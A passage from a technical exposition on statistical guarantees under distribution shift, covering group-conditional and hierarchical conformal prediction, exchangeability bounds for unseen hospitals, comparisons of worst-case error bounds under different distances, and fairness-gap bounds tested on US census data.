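With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration sample, the coverage in a group with share $p_G$ differs from $1-\alpha$ by at most

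$$\frac1{p_G}\left(c\,\sqrt{\frac kn}+\frac kn+\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}n}\right),$$

where $k$ is the number of groups and $c$ is an unspecified constant. With groups A, B and C, 10,000 calibration cases, $\alpha=0.10$ and $\delta=0.05$, the terms without $c$ already add up to 0.04 for group A and 0.54 for group C. The theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing for a group as small as C. A second version of the method repeats the regression for every new case and candidate answer. Its error, averaged over calibration samples, is at most $k/(p_G(n+1))$, or 0.006 for group C, but it takes much more computing time.

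The faster version did better in practice than its theorem suggests. Bairaktari and colleagues used it to predict incomes in 31 US states without giving the method each person's state. Within states, it came closer to the required coverage than ordinary calibration or calibration to the hardest state did. On CivilComments, with 16 overlapping groups, it was the most accurate method once groups averaged more than about 500 calibration cases. When they averaged 250, calibrating by label alone worked better.

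### A bound for a new group

A guarantee for a hospital that supplied no data needs a further assumption, usually that the known groups and the new group are exchangeable draws from a population of groups. The hospitals can differ by any amount, but the way they were chosen must not make the new one likely to be harder or easier to predict than the others.

Let $R_1,\dots,R_K$ be a fixed model's losses in the known groups and $R_{K+1}$ its loss in the new one. By exchangeability, each of the $K+1$ groups has the same probability of having a loss strictly above all the others. Only one group can be in that position, so these equal probabilities add up to at most 1, and

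$$\Pr\Bigl(R_{K+1}>\max_{k\le K}R_k\Bigr)\ \le\ \frac1{K+1}.$$

With 19 known hospitals, the new hospital's loss exceeds the highest known loss with probability at most 5%. If A, B and C were three hospitals, a fourth could have an error rate above 0.30 with probability up to 25%. The inequality doesn't limit how far above 0.30 that error rate could be. It also requires that the model wasn't trained on the known hospitals' data, because that training would make those hospitals easier for the model than the new one.

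More hospitals allow a tighter bound. The new loss exceeds the $j$-th highest known loss with probability at most $j/(K+1)$, so with 99 hospitals, the fifth highest loss gives a bound that fails with probability at most 5%. If the analyst has only measured losses, the highest of the hospitals' separate 95% upper limits can replace the highest true loss. With 19 hospitals, the total chance of failure is then at most 10%, with up to 5% from the draw of the new hospital and up to 5% from sampling error.

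*Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) applies the same ranking argument to prediction sets. The method finds the threshold each hospital would need for 90% coverage and takes a high quantile of those thresholds. With 19 calibration hospitals and a 5% chance of failure, that quantile is the largest threshold. The resulting sets cover at least 90% of the new hospital's observed patients with probability at least 95%.

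### Hierarchical conformal prediction

Sometimes the aim is only to cover one patient from a new hospital with a given probability. Pooling all the calibration cases doesn't achieve this, because patients at one hospital tend to resemble each other. Suppose five hospitals supply 1,000 cases each, and scores differ between hospitals but not within them. Ordinary conformal prediction at 90% treats these as 5,000 independent cases and sets the threshold at the highest of the five scores. A new hospital's score exceeds that threshold with probability 1/6, so coverage is only 83%.

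Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, proposed four solutions:

- *Single subsampling* draws one case from each group and applies ordinary conformal prediction to them. It is valid but ignores most of the data.
- *Repeated subsampling* averages over many such draws. The original proof guaranteed coverage of only $1-2\alpha$.
- *Pooling distributions* gives every group the same total weight and takes a quantile of the combined scores. The original guarantee holds only as the number of groups grows.
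- *Double conformal prediction* takes a quantile within each group and then a quantile across groups. It allows for half the failure probability at each stage and tends to give needlessly large sets.

Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, replaced these with *hierarchical conformal prediction*. Each of the $K$ calibration groups gets a weight of $1/(K+1)$, divided equally among its cases. The remaining $1/(K+1)$ goes to an infinite score, standing in for the unseen group. The threshold is the $1-\alpha$ quantile of this weighted list. If the new group's scores were known and used in place of infinity, the symmetry between groups would give the required coverage. Using infinity cannot lower the threshold, so the coverage still holds.

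Lee and colleagues also showed that repeated subsampling is the same method applied to resampled data, which raises its guarantee to $1-\alpha$ if the group sizes are exchangeable too. Pooling distributions is the same method with a slightly higher $\alpha$, so its coverage can fall short by at most $(1-\alpha)/(K+1)$. They compared the methods in simulations with a required coverage of 80%, using half the groups for calibration.

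| Method | Coverage, 20 groups of 2 | Interval width | Coverage, 100 groups of 5 | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical conformal | 85.5% | 5.42 | 81.3% | 3.84 |
| Pooling distributions | 76.6% | 4.36 | 79.5% | 3.69 |
| Single subsampling | 81.8% | 4.82 | 80.5% | 3.85 |

With few groups, the infinite score makes the hierarchical method's prediction sets large. For 95% coverage, the infinite score's weight must be at most 0.05, which again requires at least 19 calibration groups. With exactly 19, the threshold is the highest score across all groups, and with fewer, the sets include every possible outcome. Adding more patients per hospital doesn't reduce the number of groups needed.

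A new hospital may already have treated a few patients whose outcomes are known. Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, published in August, use these cases. If the new group has $o$ known cases, the method works as follows:

1. Select known groups with more than $o$ cases, and train a general model on the others.
2. Pick one selected group at random as a "donor". Pretend that the new group will have as many cases as the donor, and drop the donor from calibration.
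3. Use the first half of the $o$ cases to adapt the model to the new group, and adapt it to each calibration group in the same way.
4. Calibrate with the remaining cases in all these groups. Only the new group's missing cases get an infinite score.

Borrowing a donor group's size restores the symmetry between the new group and the others only if group sizes are unrelated to the distribution of cases within groups. This condition would fail if, for example, large hospitals had sicker patients.

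Mallick and colleagues tested the method on the incomes of recent immigrants in California, with local areas as groups. Each trial used 20 known areas and one new area, and the required coverage was 90%.

| Known cases in the new area | Coverage | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|
| Not used (original hierarchical method) | 98.3% | $531,277 |
| 5 | 97.0% | $315,773 |
| 10 | 96.3% | $247,714 |
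| 20 | 93.8% | $174,906 |

Twenty local cases cut the width by two thirds. When calibration used only cases from the new area, the intervals were infinite with fewer than 20 cases and averaged $211,223 wide with 20. Even the best intervals are too wide for most decisions about individual people.

### When the next group is not a random draw

These guarantees hold on average over new groups. Suppose a method's sets cover 94% of patients at 95% of hospitals and 14% at the rest. The average coverage is 90%, which satisfies a 90% guarantee, but someone who deliberately picks one of the bad hospitals gets 14%. Duchi and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee useful coverage in each particular environment without further assumptions.

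The $1/(K+1)$ bound fails in the same way. If an adversary can inspect $m$ new hospitals and send the model to the one where it does worst, the highest of all $K+m$ losses belongs to a new hospital with probability up to $m/(K+m)$. With 19 known hospitals, the failure probability rises from 5% for $m=1$ to 50% for $m=19$, and approaches 100% as $m$ grows. The same formula gives the chance that a model installed at $m$ random hospitals will have a loss above the bound at one or more of them.

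This can happen without malice. Hospitals that share data for research may have better equipment than those that buy the finished product, in which case the known hospitals are not exchangeable with the new one. A partial remedy is to assume a limit on the selection. If the hospitals are independent draws and no kind of hospital is more than $c$ times as likely to come next as in a random draw, the failure probability is at most $c/(K+1)$. With 19 hospitals and $c=3$, this bound is 15%. It holds even if the adversary chooses after seeing the known losses.

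The 5% is also an average over possible draws of the known hospitals. A draw of 19 may include none of the hard ones, and the chance that more than a tenth of all hospitals exceed the highest known loss can be as high as $0.9^{19}$, or about 14%. To be 95% confident that at most 5% of hospitals exceed it, an analyst needs 59 known hospitals.

The random draw isn't needed if the hospitals differ only in their mix of patients. Hore, Chatterjee and Choudhury (2026), in *Multi-source conformal prediction*, assume that the distribution of outcomes for a given input is the same everywhere, and they calibrate with cases similar to the new one. The new hospital's mix of inputs then doesn't have to be a mixture of the known ones, but each kind of input must occur somewhere in the sources. An adversary may choose the new hospital's patients, but not the distribution of outcomes for a given kind of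 patient.

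## Comparing how tight the bounds are

For the same model and source data, the methods described so far give upper bounds on the error rate ranging from 0.094 to 0.364. Much of that spread comes from the choice of populations to cover, so a smaller upper bound does not by itself indicate a better method. A fair comparison of two methods uses the same uncertainty set for both, or at least chooses each set's radius so that the set is just large enough to include the same target.

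*Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) ranks nine bounds for classifiers that may decline to answer. Methods based on the exact binomial limit or on betting were tightest on all four datasets, and those based on CVaR or distributionally robust optimization were always looser. But the test cases came from the same population as the calibration cases. As the paper points out, the looser bounds are looser because they protect against distribution shift, which this test did not include.

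### Three sources of excess

Let $Q_0$ be the population on which people actually use the model, $R(\mathcal U)$ the worst-case loss over the uncertainty set, $B$ the bound an analyst would compute with perfect knowledge of the source, and $\hat B$ the bound computed from a sample. Then

$$\hat B-R(Q_0)=\underbrace{R(\mathcal U)-R(Q_0)}_{\text{set}}+\underbrace{B-R(\mathcal U)}_{\text{relaxation}}+\underbrace{\hat B-B}_{\text{sampling}} .$$

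The gap between a worst-case bound and actual performance under shift has three parts. The first exists because the set of shifts the bound covers contains worse shifts than the one that occurs. The second arises when the calculation replaces the problem with an easier one, and it is zero for a sharp bound. The third is the allowance for a finite sample.

Suppose the target in the running example has shares 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10. The analyst knows only that at most 0.10 of the share has moved, but the software takes a Hellinger radius, so the analyst converts the 0.10 limit into one.

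| Step | Error rate | Added by this step |
|---|---|---|
| Actual target | 0.081 | |
| Worst target with total variation at most 0.10 | 0.094 | 0.013 (set) |
| Bound after conversion to a Hellinger radius | 0.153 | 0.059 (relaxation) |
| Same bound with Hoeffding limits from 10,000 cases | 0.190 | 0.037 (sampling) |

The total excess is 0.109, and most of it is avoidable. Working directly with total variation removes the relaxation, and then using the exact binomial limits gives 0.107, which reduces the excess to 0.026.

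The set part is negative when the target's loss is higher than the worst case in the set, which can happen only when the target lies outside the set. With shares of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, for example, the error rate would be 0.12, above the worst case of 0.094. The loose bound of 0.190 would still hold, but only because its other two parts outweigh the negative set part. A bound may therefore hold on real data even though its uncertainty set is wrong, and a sharper calculation using the same set could produce a bound that fails.

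More labels shrink the sampling part, and better mathematics shrinks the relaxation part, but only a justified restriction on the shifts can shrink the set part. *Welfare at Risk* uses the term "price of robustness" for what is given up by using a larger set. In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li and colleagues studied this tradeoff in training by comparing distributionally robust optimization with robust satisficing, which fixes a tolerable loss instead of a radius. Robust satisficing could do better when the assumed shift was much too small. Distributionally robust optimization did better once its set covered the true shift, but its results got worse again as the radius grew far beyond that.

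For Wasserstein sets, the sampling part can be expressed as extra radius. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that, with enough cases, the worst-case fairness gap computed from $N$ cases at radius $\delta$ is at most the population's worst-case gap at radius $\delta+\alpha/\sqrt N$. At the sample sizes their main guarantee requires, the added term at most doubles the radius. The result limits how pessimistic an audit can be, but it doesn't limit how large a shift the audit covers.

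### Seven bounds for one model

All seven bounds in the next table are for the model with error rates 0.04, 0.10 and 0.30.

| Bound | Populations covered | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.094 | At most 0.10 of the share moves between groups | Data inside the groups stay the same |
| 0.095 | Shares within chi-squared distance 0.214 | Data inside the groups stay the same |
| 0.144 | At most 0.10 of the share moves, and at most 5% of each group's cases change | Both limits hold |
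| 0.15 | No group becomes more than five times as common | Data inside the groups stay the same |
| 0.30 | Any mixture of A, B and C | Data inside the groups stay the same, and the list is complete |
| 0.34 | No kind of case becomes more than five times as common | No new kinds of case appear |
| 0.364 | Any mixture of A, B and C, with 500 labelled cases from C | As for 0.30, plus independent held-out cases; 95% confidence |

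The first six bounds are sharp for the sets of populations they cover, and they assume the source distribution is known. The last bound covers the same populations as the bound of 0.30, so the difference of 0.064 between them is entirely a margin for sampling error.

Part of this order holds for any model, because if one set contains another, the larger set's worst-case loss is at least as high. The set of all mixtures contains the sets behind 0.094, 0.095 and 0.15. The set behind 0.144 contains the one behind 0.094, because it allows the data inside the groups to change but doesn't require it. A fivefold cap on every kind of case permits everything that a fivefold cap on groups permits, so 0.34 could not have been below 0.15.

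The rest of the order depends on the data. Neither of the first two sets contains the other. If groups A and B swapped error rates, the total variation bound would be 0.121 and the chi-squared bound 0.120, which reverses their order. If group C's error rate were 0.50, the bounds of 0.30 and 0.34 would become 0.50 and 0.39, which also reverses their order. Ehyaei and colleagues' set, which fixes the share of every group and label, shares only the source population with a pure share-shift set, and those two sets cannot be ranked in general.

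Setting the radii to reach a common target helps, but the ranking of the bounds can depend on which target is chosen. In the earlier comparison of five distances, the target moved 0.10 from A to C, and the Wasserstein bound was the highest, at 0.108. If the same 0.10 moves from B to C instead, the target is only half as far away in Wasserstein distance, because B and C are neighbouring age bands. The Wasserstein bound is then 0.088, below the total variation bound of 0.094. A comparison of distances should therefore be repeated for several plausible targets.

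### The cost of converting distances

Kang and colleagues note that their Hellinger certificates also apply to total variation, through the inequalities

$$H^2\ \le\ \mathrm{TV}\ \le\ \sqrt2\,H .$$

If total variation is at most 0.10, the first inequality guarantees only that the Hellinger distance is at most $\sqrt{0.10}=0.316$. The share-shift bound at that radius is 0.153, and the worst shares are about 0.41, 0.21 and 0.39. Group C could grow almost eightfold within that radius, but could only triple under the original total variation limit.

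The target with shares 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 is at Hellinger distance 0.124. An analyst who knows only this distance and converts it to total variation has to allow for a total variation of up to 0.175, which gives a bound of 0.114 instead of 0.094. Converting from total variation to Hellinger distance and back loosens the bound even more. A total variation of 0.10 becomes a Hellinger radius of 0.316 and then a total variation of 0.447, which gives a bound of 0.184.

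The conversion loosens the bound so much because it has to hold for all pairs of populations. Its extreme case is a tenth of the source disappearing and entirely new cases replacing it, which can't happen when only the shares of A, B and C change. Checking the corners of the set of permitted shares shows that the Hellinger distance is at most 0.172 when at most 0.10 of the share moves. The bound at that radius is 0.107, so this short calculation removes most of the looseness from the conversion.

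Converting from one distance to another loosens the bound more when individual cases can change. At a total variation of 0.10, the sharp bound is 0.168, while converting to a Hellinger radius of 0.316 and applying the formula of Weber and colleagues gives 0.430. An analyst who has evidence about one distance should look for a method that uses that distance before converting to another.

### Measuring the relaxation by search

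The true worst-case loss is often unknown, but the loss on any population in the set is a lower limit on it. If a search finds a permitted population with loss $L$ and the bound is $B$, the worst case lies between $L$ and $B$, so the bound is too high by at most $B-L$. In the conversion example, a search over shares would find a loss of 0.094, and the gap between that and the bound of 0.153 would reveal the problem.

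A large gap can also result from a poor search. With 20 groups, for example, only one of the 380 ways to choose a donor and a recipient moves share from the best group to the worst. Random searches like those of Kang and colleagues and of Weber and colleagues therefore give only an upper limit on the relaxation. A search that picks shifts for their high measured loss also selects for noise, so the analyst should remeasure the chosen shift's loss on new cases.

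*Distributionally Robust Risk Evaluation with Low-Rank Perturbations* (2026) instead constructs bad populations systematically. It considers shifts confined to a few chosen directions in the data and adjusts a permitted population by gradient steps to increase the loss. After every step, it returns an interval that contains the worst-case loss, so the user can stop once the interval is narrow enough. The paper also shows that the right directions to search depend on the loss and the permitted amount of shift, and are not generally those in which the source varies most.

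Real target populations can also supply the lower limit. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (2023) tests bounds on how differently a model can treat similar people. The researchers trained on census data from California and used the Wasserstein distances between states to estimate a radius. Their lower bound closely followed the worst unfairness observed in other states. The upper bound was moderately higher, and was tighter for networks trained with the guarantee in mind.

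Some of Kang and colleagues' figures show that a bound over a larger set can also reveal relaxation. They bounded the error rate of an income classifier over populations with equal base rates. The bounds in the third column below allow the data within groups to change. The last column applies Weber and colleagues' formula to the classifier's average error rate, about 0.148, with no requirement on base rates.

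| Hellinger radius | Equal base rates, only shares change | Equal base rates, anything may change | No requirement, anything may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.182 | 0.274 | 0.261 |
| 0.2 | 0.243 | 0.414 | 0.394 |
| 0.3 | 0.297 | 0.559 | 0.537 |
| 0.4 | 0.349 | 0.701 | 0.679 |
| 0.5 | 0.397 | 0.828 | 0.808 |

The bounds in the last column are lower than those in the third, even though the last column covers more populations and its true worst case therefore can't be lower. The third column's bounds must be at least 0.013 to 0.022 higher than necessary, because of either the grid used in the calculation or an allowance for sampling. Both bounds are valid for populations with equal base rates, so an analyst can report the smaller one.

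Kang and colleagues ran the same calculation for a hypothetical model with an error rate of 0.148 in every group. When only the groups' shares could change, its bound stayed at 0.148 at every radius, far below the real classifier's. The two models' bounds differed by only 0.004 to 0.008 when any part of the distribution could change.

### The comparison with a Wasserstein certificate

Kang and colleagues also compared their method with WRM, a certificate by Sinha and colleagues that uses the dual formula for Wasserstein distance. To match the two radii, they generated data for which both distances have simple formulas. The inputs have two dimensions, and each of two equally common classes follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred at $(-2,-0.5)$ or $(2,0.5)$. The sign of the second coordinate is the sensitive attribute. Moving every input by the same vector $v$ gives

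$$W_2=\lVert v\rVert,\qquad H=\sqrt{1-e^{-\lVert v\rVert^2/8}} .$$

A move of 1 corresponds to a Hellinger distance of 0.343. Because WRM needs smooth functions, the researchers used a smooth loss and a tiny network with hidden layers of four and two units. They report that their bound was much tighter and remained informative for large shifts. For very small shifts, the bound didn't exist because no population with equal base rates was close enough.

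Kang and colleagues' method has a considerable advantage because it only has to cover populations with equal base rates, while WRM also has to cover populations with unequal ones. In the source, about 69% of people with a positive second coordinate belong to the second class, compared with 31% of the others. The nearest population with equal base rates is at Hellinger distance 0.139, which corresponds to a move of 0.39. Moving all the inputs together never makes the base rates equal, no matter how far they move, so Kang and colleagues' bound covers none of the shifted populations that match the two radii.

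An earlier experiment by Weber and colleagues had no such requirement. They used a similar Gaussian mixture, with networks of various widths and depths, and compared their Hellinger bound with two Wasserstein bounds, WRM and one based on the Lipschitz constant. All three approached the source loss as the shift shrank. WRM quickly became vacuous as the shift grew. Both Wasserstein bounds loosened as the networks got larger, while the Hellinger bound hardly depended on the network.

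For the best linear classifier on Kang and colleagues' data, moving every input by 1 towards the boundary from one side raises the error rate from 0.02 to about 0.07. At the matching radius, the worst error rate is 0.35 for the Hellinger set and 0.51 for the Wasserstein set, which includes shifts that concentrate the movement on the cases nearest the boundary. So even a perfectly sharp Wasserstein bound would still be the looser one in this comparison under 0-1 loss.

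WRM also uses a relaxation. To make the inner maximisation reliable, it allows only multipliers $\lambda$ above a limit that depends on the curvature of the network's loss. In the earlier example with group C and a Wasserstein radius of 0.02, the best multiplier was 1 and gave a bound of 0.41, whereas a method restricted to multipliers of at least 5 would have given 0.45. This restriction explains why WRM's bounds are looser for larger networks, but neither experiment separates its effect from that of the difference between the sets.

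### Fairness bounds tested on census data

Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, tested their bounds on real changes between populations. They bound the gap between two groups' acceptance rates instead of the loss. Let $a_g$ be the acceptance rate of group $g$ in the source. Under covariate shift, with $\chi^2_g$ the chi-squared distance between the group's target and source inputs, they prove

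$$\text{gap}(Q)\ \le\ \text{gap}(P)+\sum_g\sqrt{a_g(1-a_g)\,\chi^2_g} .$$

This is the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument that gave the chi-squared bound for share shifts. If the distance is 0.25 in both groups, the gap can grow by up to 0.50 when the model accepts half of each group, but by at most 0.22 when it accepts 5% of each.

To compute the bound under label shift, the paper takes the most that the fraction of qualified people in each group can change, multiplies it by the difference between the acceptance rates of qualified and unqualified people, and adds the results for the two groups. This difference is larger for a more accurate classifier, so its acceptance gap between the groups is more sensitive to label shift.

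Suppose a lender accepts 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones. If 50% of one group and 40% of the other are qualified, the gap between the groups' acceptance rates is 0.06. If the qualified fraction of each group can change by up to 0.05, the bound on the gap is 0.12. The gap reaches 0.12 if the first group's fraction rises by 0.05 and the second's falls by 0.05, but it stays at 0.06 if both rise by 0.05. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulation in which the fraction of qualified people responded to the model's past decisions. The bound was very tight when the groups' acceptance rates moved in opposite directions and too high when they moved together.

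The test on real data used about 1.6 million US census survey records from all fifty states between 2014 and 2018. The models predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, with separate acceptance thresholds for women and men. A statistical test suggested that states differed mainly in the inputs and that changes over time affected mainly the label, so the researchers chose the bounds to match.

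| Shift | Assumption | Gap measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state to another | Covariate shift | Among qualified people | Bound held, and was tighter near accurate thresholds |
| One state to another | Covariate shift | Among all people | Useful for only some thresholds |
| 2014 to 2018, same state | Label shift | Among all people | Bound held, and had the same order of magnitude as the actual change |

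These results are encouraging because neither assumption held exactly. But the formulas take the size of each shift as an input, so the test provides little evidence about whether an analyst could have chosen the right radius beforehand. A model can also have a small gap and a high loss if it becomes equally bad for women and men.

### What a reported bound must state

Chen and colleagues argue that a fairness guarantee without a bound on its robustness is like a measurement without its uncertainty. A bound on the loss needs similar context. For the running example, a complete statement could read:

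The model's error rate was 0.068 on 10,000 independent held-out cases from the source hospital: 7,000 in group A, 2,500 in B and 500 in C. The source shares of these groups are known to be 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. With 95% confidence, the error rate is at most 0.107 in any population that differs from the source by a shift of at most 0.10 of the population between groups. The bound assumes that the data within each group stay the same and that no new groups appear. In the worst case, 0.10 of the population shifts from A to C, giving shares of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15.

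The statement describes the uncertainty set in words to avoid confusion between conventions for the same distance. The analyst should also explain the choice of 0.10, for example by citing past changes in the hospital's patients. If the calculation isn't sharp, the analyst should also report the worst loss found by a search, so that readers can see how much the relaxation might have loosened the bound. If the analyst tried several groupings or models on the same cases, the analyst has to report how many and whether the confidence level accounts for them.

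Publishing each group's upper limit, here 0.045, 0.114 and 0.346, is also useful. A hospital where group C makes up a quarter of patients can then see that the 0.107 bound doesn't apply to it and compute its own from the limits. A reader who suspects that 5% of the cases inside each group might change can add 0.05 to 0.107 and use 0.157.
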